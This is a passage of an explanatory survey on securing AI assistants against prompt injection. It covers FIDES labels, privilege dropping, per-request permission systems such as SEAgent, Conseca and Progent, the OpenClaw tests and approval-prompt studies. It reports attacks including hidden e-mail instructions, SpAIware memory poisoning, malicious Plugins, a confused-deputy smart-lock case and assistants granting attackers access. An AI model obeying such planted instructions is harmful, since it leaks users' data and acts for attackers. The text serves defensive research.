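With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Without checks, the extra machinery reduced utility by only 6.3%, according to the paper's summary, but that figure applies only to o1. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 points, because the model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

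A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it, checks included, with the basic planner without checks, which is open to attack. The share of completed tasks then falls from 84% to 61% with o1, and to 50% with GPT-4o. FIDES's gain over the basic planner also varied by setting. In the travel tasks with GPT-4o, the basic planner with checks did much better than FIDES (73% against 41%), because many travel tools were allowed even in an untrusted conversation and FIDES only added steps at which the model could go wrong.

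Many of the failures were intended. Several of the benchmark's banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. If an employee asked an assistant to follow the company's travel policy, FIDES would also block the action unless somebody had marked the policy as trusted.

One success is more worrying than these failures, because the assistant completed the task by guessing and broke no rule in doing so. It had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the assistant looked only at the amounts, decided that a large one was suspicious and changed the password.

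Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it. Their figures therefore do not measure how well an assistant works when it acts on yes-or-no answers from untrusted text.

### Counting the approvals

Nine months later, several of the same researchers argued in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) that such comparisons understate the value of labels, because products without labels usually need a person's approval before doing anything consequential. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files in Microsoft's code editor without approval but needs it for other tool calls. A benchmark that ignores these interruptions counts work that a person had to supervise as if the product had done it alone.

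An assistant with labels has to ask for approval only when a tool call fails the policy check. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each design needed and the tasks it completed without any. They also built a planner on top of FIDES, called Prudentia, which tells the model what the labels and rules are. Before the model opens hidden text, Prudentia prompts it to explain why it needs the text and which tools it will call afterwards.

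These are the shares of AgentDojo tasks completed without a single approval:

| Model | Approval for every consequential call | Labels, no variables | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, the design without labels needed about 52 approvals over all the tasks it completed, FIDES about 41 and Prudentia about 7. The three reasoning models did better when told about the rules, but GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES.

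Prudentia also cost more, averaging between 4 and 6 US cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with about 1 cent or less for labels without variables. The researchers had not tried to reduce this cost, and a few cents is little to pay if it saves an employee from reading several approval windows.

Prudentia did best on WASP, a benchmark in which an assistant uses simulated copies of Reddit and the programmers' site GitLab. Attacks diverted the basic assistant in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the assistant could do without reading what other people had written.

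### Who may make an exception

Systems that track information need a way to relax a label. Declassification lowers the information's secrecy level, as when a company publishes its annual results. Endorsement raises its trust level, as when an editor checks a reader's letter and prints it. Both are exceptions to the rule that labels only become more restrictive, so a system has to control who may grant them.

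Prudentia lets the user endorse a piece of hidden text. If a harmless e-mail lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the e-mail once and let the assistant work through the list, instead of approving all ten calls.

Making one decision instead of ten reduces the risk that she stops reading the approval windows, but it also makes a mistake more harmful. If the e-mail contains an eleventh instruction in white letters on a white background, she endorses that too. With ten separate windows, she would at least see an unexpected request to look up a salary. The experiments did not measure how often people would notice, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop any harmful call. They leave the design of the approval windows to later work and suggest that the windows show the labels and origin of the text.

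They deliberately gave Prudentia no equivalent option for secrecy. Whether the manager may disclose a salary depends on who will receive it and why, so they preferred that she approve each disclosure separately. Declassifying the figure once would let the assistant send it to anyone for the rest of the conversation.

Software can also grant exceptions. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a classifier finds no attack in it. The company would then rely on that classifier for every such document, and Nasr and colleagues got past all the classifiers they tested. The policy check would still run on every call, but an attacker could influence the labels it uses.

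### Dropping to the writer's privileges

The National Cyber Security Centre proposes that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, which is simpler than a system of labels. David C credits the idea to an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, and applies it to e-mail. A company would not give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so it should not give that access to a model reading the outsider's e-mail.

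In the workplace assistant's access matrix, for example, an outside correspondent may not look up salaries, search documents or send messages. After reading a supplier's e-mail, the assistant can therefore only report to the manager. It can give the manager a summary but cannot send it to anyone else.

When the writer is a colleague, the assistant should keep only the permissions that both the manager and the writer have:

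```
permissions after reading  =  permissions before  ∩  permissions of the writer
```

If the assistant reads an e-mail from Martin Weber, it can still look up his salary, because both he and the manager may see it, but it can no longer look up the manager's. If it then reads an e-mail from another member of her team, it cannot look up any salary, because neither employee may see the other's.

Kenneth Biba had proposed a similar rule for military computers in the 1970s. Most work on military security at the time concerned disclosure, and Biba was concerned with sabotage. His example was a database of transport routes that many programs could safely read, but that an enemy could corrupt to disrupt logistics in an emergency. He gave every program and file an integrity level, based on the damage that improper changes could do. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program's level falls to that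 of the least reliable file it has read:

```
level after reading  =  min(level before, level of the file)
```

A program may change only files at or below its current level, so false data in a low-level file cannot reach a high-level one, however many programs handle it on the way. FIDES's trust labels follow the same principle with two levels. The Security Centre's rule uses each writer's actual permissions, which do not form a single ranking, so it takes their intersection instead of a minimum level.

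Biba also described the main drawback. A program that reads one unreliable file can lose the right to change the files it needs, and only a restart restores that right. An assistant under the Security Centre's rule would likewise have to start a new conversation. Variables in FIDES reduce the problem, because the planning model can use an e-mail without reading it.

Biba considered a variant in which a program may change any file, but the file's level then falls too. He rejected it because careless use would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level, and it marks improper changes without preventing them. The mark is useful for an assistant's memory, however. If the note that SpAIware planted in ChatGPT's memory had kept the web page's untrusted label, every later conversation that read it would have become untrusted too.

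The privilege-dropping rule is easier to explain than FIDES, but it does not protect secrets that are already in the conversation. Suppose the manager looks up another team member's salary, and the same assistant later reads an e-mail from Martin Weber asking it to send him the figure. Both the manager and Martin may send messages to anyone, so the assistant keeps that permission and can reveal the salary. A secrecy label would prevent this, because Martin is not a permitted reader.

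### When everything becomes secret or untrusted

Each new source can make a conversation's label more restrictive but never less. After a day of work, an assistant may have read documents from five departments, and its user may be the only person permitted to read all of them. The assistant can then answer her but cannot send its work to anyone else. If the software labels saved results the same way, they will restrict the next conversation that uses them.

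Employees whose requests are repeatedly refused will look for workarounds, such as copying the text into an ordinary e-mail, so Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability applies here too. A company can reduce refusals by starting a new conversation for each task, which also fits the principle of least privilege, or by keeping more text in variables.

Researchers have also tried to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those alone, so the new reply carries only their labels. If Ben's note drew only on the second document, he could send the new version to Dev. This is safe because the model writes the new version without access to the first document. If the method instead kept the original note and removed the first document's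 label, a wrong guess about which document the model had used could disclose the first document.

### False content, honest users and hidden choices

A label records where text came from but not whether it is true. The quarantined model has no tools, but a hostile e-mail can still make it write an empty or misleading summary. In AgentDojo's travel setting, one attack tries to get the assistant to recommend a particular place. Costa and colleagues do not try to prevent this attack, since it neither changes which tools the assistant calls nor reveals private data. They suggest warning users that the text is untrusted, which would help a manager who reads the warning before acting on the summary.

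False content can also redirect an action that the user did request, as when the manager asks for a signed contract to be sent to the address in an impostor's e-mail. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, FIDES does not send the contract, even when the e-mail is genuine. The AgentDojo tests used the looser version of the trusted-action rule, which would have allowed the contract to go to the impostor.

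FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the data that passes through each step but not what someone can infer from the choice of steps. If the assistant reads a message from Martin and then opens the parental-leave form, anyone who can see that sequence may guess what he wrote, even though neither call contains any of his message. Liang and colleagues used choices of this kind to reconstruct users' questions. Preventing such inferences entirely would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the assistant has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive. The labels also do not cover packet sizes or timing.

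Finally, FIDES treats everything the user types as trusted. If the manager copies a paragraph from a supplier's website into her request, she can defeat FIDES by accident, because it labels the pasted text as trusted too. Willison had made the same assumption and also warned about pasted text. An employee who wants to know what a colleague earns can type the question himself rather than hide an instruction in an e-mail. FIDES will label his question as trusted, so the payroll server still has to check whether he may see the answer.

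## Deciding permissions from a conversation, 2025–2026

An access token can prove that the manager may see Martin Weber's salary, and a label can keep the figure from people who may not see it. Neither limits the assistant to what she has asked it to do. While it summarises the travel policy for her, it can still look up her whole team's salaries and write to anyone, because she can. Under least privilege, the assistant would get those permissions only when one of her requests needed them, so some part of the system has to work out from her words which permissions each request needs.

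### A task without a developer

On an Android phone, an app's developer chooses from a fixed list of permissions, and the user sees that choice when she installs the app. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because an app usually has a single purpose. Its developer knows beforehand what it has to do, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs the permissions it requests. An assistant has no fixed purpose, and nobody has written a program for its task. The user describes the task in a sentence, and the model works out the steps as it goes.

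In their example, a user tells a browser assistant to comment on issue 745 in GitLab that the work is done. The assistant needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have no other access to GitLab or the browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The assistant now needs to read the discussion but not write anything. The software could clear the conversation and work out the permissions again, which is safe but discards what the assistant has learned. If it keeps the conversation, it has to decide on new permissions while strangers' text is in the context window.

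A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the steps in advance, as in a scripted chatbot. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes a range from workflows that developers define to workflows that the model chooses. It concludes that the more flexible designs give attackers more ways in.

### Three requests and their permissions

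Suppose the manager asks the workplace assistant to draft a letter confirming Martin Weber's salary. She reads the draft and tells the assistant to send it to him. Then she adds, "And let accounts know." These are the smallest sets of permissions after each request:

```
after request 1    look up salary    employee:   Martin Weber

after request 2    send message      recipient:  Martin Weber
                                     text:       the letter she read
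                                     times:      1

after request 3    send message      recipient:  ?
                                     text:       ?
                                     times:      1
```

The first request requires permission to look up one salary but not to send a message, since a draft stays in the conversation. The second requires permission to send one message with a known recipient and text. The assistant no longer needs the payroll database by then, so the software should withdraw permission to look up salaries. If the software keeps that permission in case she asks again, an instruction hidden in a later document could cause the assistant to use it.

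The third request is ambiguous. "Accounts" could mean the clerk who files such letters or the whole accounts department, where Martin works. "Let know" could mean telling them that the letter has gone out or telling them what he earns. Under one reading, a clerk gets a harmless notice, while under another, all of Martin's colleagues learn his salary. A secrecy label on the figure could prevent that disclosure, but it would not show which reading she meant.

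Even if the software picks the right meaning, it can write the wrong rule. Suppose she means the clerk, whose address is accounts@company.example, and the software writes this:

```
allow "send message" if the recipient's address contains "accounts"
```

The rule also permits a message to accounts@supplier.example. If the supplier has planted an instruction in an e-mail that the assistant reads, the monitor will apply the rule correctly and let the resulting message through.

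### Rules that people write in advance

One way to avoid translating each request is to write rules that apply to every task. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) use mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs all programs, whatever each one requests. Their system, SEAgent, gives each tool five labels, which record, for example, how sensitive its action is and whether its output is trustworthy. In their experiments, a language model proposed the labels and a person corrected them.

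While the assistant works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, databases and other assistants have passed information to one another. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the graph against the rules. One rule blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that changes something important.

This rule works without anyone interpreting the manager's request, but it can't distinguish one request from another. If the company labels incoming mail as unfiltered and sending mail as sensitive, the assistant can't reply to a supplier whose e-mail it has just read, even when the manager asks it to.

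SEAgent permits any action that no rule covers, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. A rule can also leave the decision to the user, who may refuse, allow the action once, or choose "Always allow this pattern". The last choice adds a permanent exception to the policy, which users usually cannot do under mandatory access control.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected assistant and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another benchmark, which Ji and colleagues had extended with poisoned documents. They measured usefulness on API-Bank instead, and did not report how many of AgentDojo's user tasks the assistant could still do with SEAgent. On API-Bank, SEAgent made slightly more correct tool calls than the unprotected assistant in tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but fewer in tasks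 that needed two (71.3%, compared with 79.3% for the unprotected assistant). It raised two false alarms, both after the assistant had consulted Wikipedia.

The graph also covers confused deputy attacks between two assistants. In one demonstration, a web-search assistant from an outside developer asks a smart-lock assistant to open the front door. The search assistant has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock assistant obeys. SEAgent traces the path from the unverified assistant to the lock and blocks the call. The researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks and tested the defence only on this case.

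### Rules that a model writes for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes new rules for every request. The model receives the request, descriptions of the tools, and whatever context the developer trusts, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses. It never receives the contents of e-mails or files, so text hidden there cannot influence the rules. For each function, the rules specify whether the assistant may call it and with which values, and give a reason. Ordinary code then blocks every action the rules don't allow.

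The paper prints the rules for a request to answer urgent work e-mails, made by a user named Alice. The written explanation and the patterns that the code checks do not quite agree:

| Explanation | What the pattern accepts |
|---|---|
| The sender must be Alice | Any sender whose name contains "alice" |
| The recipient must be on the list of work addresses | Any address at work.com |
| The subject must contain "urgent" | Any subject that contains "urgent" |

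The last pattern matches its explanation but not the request. If a colleague reports a failure under the subject "Server down", the rule will block a reply with the same subject. None of this mattered in the prototype, where mail travelled only between accounts on one computer. But someone who approved the policy after reading the explanation would have approved something different from what they had read. Conseca relies on experts, or perhaps on software, to check that the policy and its explanation agree.

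Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by e-mail, on a Linux computer with ten user accounts. Over five trials, the assistant completed an average of 14.0 tasks without rules, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes.

Another test of Conseca used a planted e-mail that told the assistant to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without rules, the assistant obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user asked the assistant to do whatever her urgent e-mails requested. The test is a useful demonstration of rules that depend on the task, but one planted e-mail is not enough to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

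The model writes the rules before the assistant has read anything, so it can't tailor them to a task whose details are in a document. If the manager forwards a to-do list and asks the assistant to carry it out, Conseca has to set the permissions without access to the list's contents.

### Rules that change during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the rules as the assistant learns more. Their system blocks any tool call that no rule allows. In their example, a user asks the assistant to do what an e-mail from Alice lists:

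1. The first rules, which the model writes from the request alone, permit only a search for that e-mail.
2. Alice's e-mail asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding permission to read mail, look up the account name and post to Slack.
3. The assistant learns the account name, and the model restricts posting to that account.
4. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it, it proposes adding permission to send e-mail.

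Progent passes each proposal to a solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical conditions always implies another. Write *A(P)* for the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow. The solver applies this test:

```
A(new rules) ⊆ A(old rules)    the change takes effect at once
otherwise                      the change needs approval
```

The restriction in step 3 takes effect immediately, while steps 2 and 4 need approval. Between approvals, the assistant's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the rules. But the solver only detects that a change adds permissions. It doesn't distinguish step 2, which serves the user, from step 4, which serves a thief, so the approver, which can be a person or an automatic setting, must decide. The manager's second request would also need approval under this definition because it adds a message, even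 though it also drops the salary lookup.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios, Progent lowered the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the assistant remained as useful. They set the approver to accept every proposal, to represent a careless user, so the solver prevented nothing in these runs. The low rates come from blocking by default and from a model that rarely proposed the permissions an attacker needed. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

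This is encouraging for ordinary attacks, but the model's judgement is also the easiest part to attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update step to relax the rules. An attacker who knows the design would write an e-mail to persuade both the assistant and the model that proposes permissions. Progent would still send the change for approval, but this helps only if the approver sometimes refuses.

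Some attacks need only the permissions that the user's task requires. In a test of CaMeL by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked her assistant to give her daughter access to the front door, using the identity number in a recent message. An attacker had inserted his own number in that message, and the assistant gave him access. The task required the assistant to read the message and grant someone access, so the attack needed no other permission. Progent's researchers exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

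### Limiting what the assistant knows

AgentSandbox, which Zhang and colleagues proposed to illustrate the 1975 principles, limits the information an assistant receives as well as its actions. A persistent assistant keeps the user's profile and never contacts outside services. It starts a temporary assistant for each task, which ends with the task, so an injected instruction cannot carry over to the next task. A data minimizer gives the temporary assistant only the information the task needs. To send Martin his letter, for example, the temporary assistant would need his address and the text but not the rest of his personnel file.

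AgentSandbox learns its sharing policy by trial and error. Software scores each outcome for privacy and success at the task, then revises the prompts that tell the components what to share. The models may not follow these prompts. A separate firewall applies fixed rules to everything that passes between the temporary assistant and the outside world.

Zhang and colleagues call the framework conceptual and the evaluation preliminary. They ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with one form of attack, a message telling the assistant to do the attacker's task before the user's. Averaged over the four settings, the attack success rate fell from 44.4% to 4.3%, while the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 83.8% to 82.0%. With AgentDojo's tool filter, tested the same way, 8.9% of attacks succeeded and the assistant completed 71.2% of the tasks.

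The four systems compare as follows:

| | Who writes the policy | What enforces it | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | People, before any task | Ordinary code | 39.1% → 0% |
| Conseca | A model, once per request | Ordinary code | Not tested |
| Progent | A model, with updates; people can add general rules | Ordinary code, with approval for new permissions | 39.9% → 1.0% |
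| AgentSandbox | Software that revises prompts after each result | Models, and a firewall with fixed rules | 44.4% → 4.3% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the four systems, because the averages are not all weighted the same way and the attacks were ready-made. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers do much better when they adapt to the defense. Adaptive attacks threaten AgentSandbox most, because it relies on models for much of its enforcement. Against the other three, an attacker has to find a rule that permits too much or get someone to add one.

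### Assistants that install other people's software

These designs assume that an assistant acts through tools that a monitor can watch. OpenClaw and similar assistants run continuously on a user's computer, with access to files and passwords, and can also install software. This software includes Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts from a public marketplace, and Plugins, which run as part of the assistant's own program.

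Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested such assistants against five classical principles:

| Principle | How current designs break it |
|---|---|
| Process isolation | Skills, files and the user's words share one context window |
| Least privilege | Skills and Plugins receive all of the assistant's permissions |
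| Protection of stored state | Memory, settings and logs lack integrity checks and access control |
| Mediation at boundaries | Every outgoing call uses the same set of credentials |
| Separation of instructions and data | A document carries the same authority as the user |

The researchers built 406 attack tasks around these failures. Each ran on a real copy of the assistant, in an isolated environment with specially marked passwords. Software then looked for the marks in nine places where data could leak, such as replies, outgoing messages and logs. For other attacks, it checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart or changed what the assistant did for the user.

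They tested three platforms: OpenClaw itself, NemoClaw, which separates the tool runner from the main program, and SeClaw, a version with many added defences. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
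| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Malicious Plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was running, because their code never passes through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load Plugins that come with Skills. This is a blunt form of least privilege, and it means users cannot extend the assistant that way. SeClaw also offers fewer settings, which made six of the ten attacks on settings impossible.

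The added defences helped some models much less. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, injected instructions succeeded 71% of the time on SeClaw, compared with 58% on OpenClaw. The researchers attribute the increase to SeClaw's structured tool calls. The model often left a password out of a notification it wrote as free text on OpenClaw, but SeClaw made it fill in a form with a field for the message body, and it put the password there. SeClaw's memory check had almost no effect on the attacks it was meant to stop. A company therefore has to test a defence with the model it plans to use.

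### Enforcing policy at the action boundary

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, whether a forbidden action would come from an outside attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims. It places enforcement at the action boundary, which includes every interface through which an assistant can reach protected files, commands, network traffic or stored memory. Several checkpoints may share enforcement if together they cover every interface. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and outside content may never add permissions.

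As evidence, the paper examines eleven published attacks and marks which of five principles each one violated:

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | All of them |
| Least privilege | 6 | Claude Code's unrestricted `ping` command |
| Complete mediation | 3 | The DeepSeek account takeover |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | SpAIware |
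| Allowance for human error | 2 | An injection against ChatGPT Operator |

The discussion of SpAIware also identifies a violation of least privilege, because ChatGPT could contact any server at any time, but the table omits it. Including it would raise the count for least privilege to seven. The researchers chose the attacks as representative examples, so the counts do not measure how common each failure is. It is also easier to identify a broken principle after an attack than to build a system that follows it. Still, every attack can be recognisably described in the older vocabulary, which supports the claim that these are failures of whole systems as well as of models.

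The paper poses three research problems: how to reliably separate instructions from data, how to track information through a model without labelling each output with every source, and how to turn a request into formal rules and verify the result. The third problem is the difficulty with the request "let accounts know".

Ideally, the request and the rules would agree on every possible action. No program can check this with certainty, because the request is in ordinary language, so the paper divides the problem into parts. Someone must define terms, such as which data is sensitive or who "accounts" are. Researchers must find restricted forms of request and rule that a program can compare reliably. The translator should have a limit on how far its rules can depart from the request, and should be able to revise them as the task develops.

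The company could do some of this now. If a rule could name recipients only by staff directory entry, the software could not write the pattern that matched the supplier's address. It would still have to find out whether the clerk should see the figure.

The choice of boundary affects what a rule can express. A browser assistant acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily refer to a comment on issue 745. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Those messages contain the action in a form that a rule can refer to, whatever the assistant clicked.

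### Objections to treating the model as untrusted

Better models may make much of this machinery unnecessary. The OpenClaw results give this some support: switching from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.6 reduced successful attacks from 69.7% to 21.9%, the same reduction as keeping GPT-5.4 and moving to SeClaw. But the better model did not help against malicious Plugins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models help but gives two reasons not to rely on them alone. A request can be ambiguous, so a model's interpretation is a weak basis for authorisation, and a model that behaves well on one input may fail on another that an attacker has adjusted. Ambiguity is a problem for rules too, though, especially when a model writes them.

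Another objection is that controls make assistants less useful. Conseca's assistant finished two fewer tasks out of 20, and SeClaw's users lost a way to extend theirs. The paper argues that a good policy permits legitimate work and that authorised people can make limited exceptions, but it concedes that nobody yet knows how to derive such policies reliably. Until then, controls will reduce usefulness most for open-ended requests, such as carrying out somebody else's to-do list. A further objection is that sufficiently capable agents will break out of any containment. The paper says that known escapes used gaps in enforcement, which call for more complete controls and do not prove that containment is impossible.

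### Asking the user

Progent can prompt a person to approve new permissions, SEAgent can prompt her about a suspicious path, and Conseca can prompt her about a whole policy before the task begins. These approvals work as a control only if she understands what she is approving.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with users' review of an assistant's actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had switched off the permission prompts because they might otherwise face hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information. It usually showed a command such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

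A prompt should therefore describe the effect of an action and anything unusual about it. If the assistant is about to send a salary to the supplier, the manager needs to see something like this:

```
Send Martin Weber's salary (54,000) to accounts@supplier.example?

This address is outside the company.
You have not mentioned it. It comes from an e-mail you received today.

[Don't send]   [Send once]
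```

Ordinary software should write this text from the tool call and its labels. If the assistant's model wrote the text, the supplier's e-mail could influence it too. Refusal should be the default, as it is in SEAgent, and a permanent exception should take more effort than one click.

People also get used to prompts and stop reading them. In an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving mail, calendar and travel. Some approved or refused each action, some relied on the assistant to ask when it was unsure, and some set standing rules beforehand. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) reports that 113 people took part and that participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the assistant went too far.

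This is direct evidence that a person in the loop often fails to stop an excessive action, but it does not isolate habit as the cause. The session took about 15 minutes and participants had nothing of their own at stake, so it can't show how people respond to their own assistants after months of prompts. They might be more careful with real salaries, or more tired of being asked.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey by Michael and Roesner, covers 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial assistants. The commercial assistants often made users choose between approving many actions by hand and letting a model decide. *Let the Agent Do It* cites this survey and another study, in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points in a task to a single one at the end. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied what influences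 people's decisions about access to their data, with the aim of automating those decisions. Automation would reduce the number of prompts, but a system that learns from careless approvals may repeat them.

If the user says "let accounts know", the assistant could ask, "Do you mean the payroll clerk or the whole department, and should they see the figure?" This is the same step as asking which Martin she meant. She can't answer by clicking OK, and her answer settles both the task and the permission.
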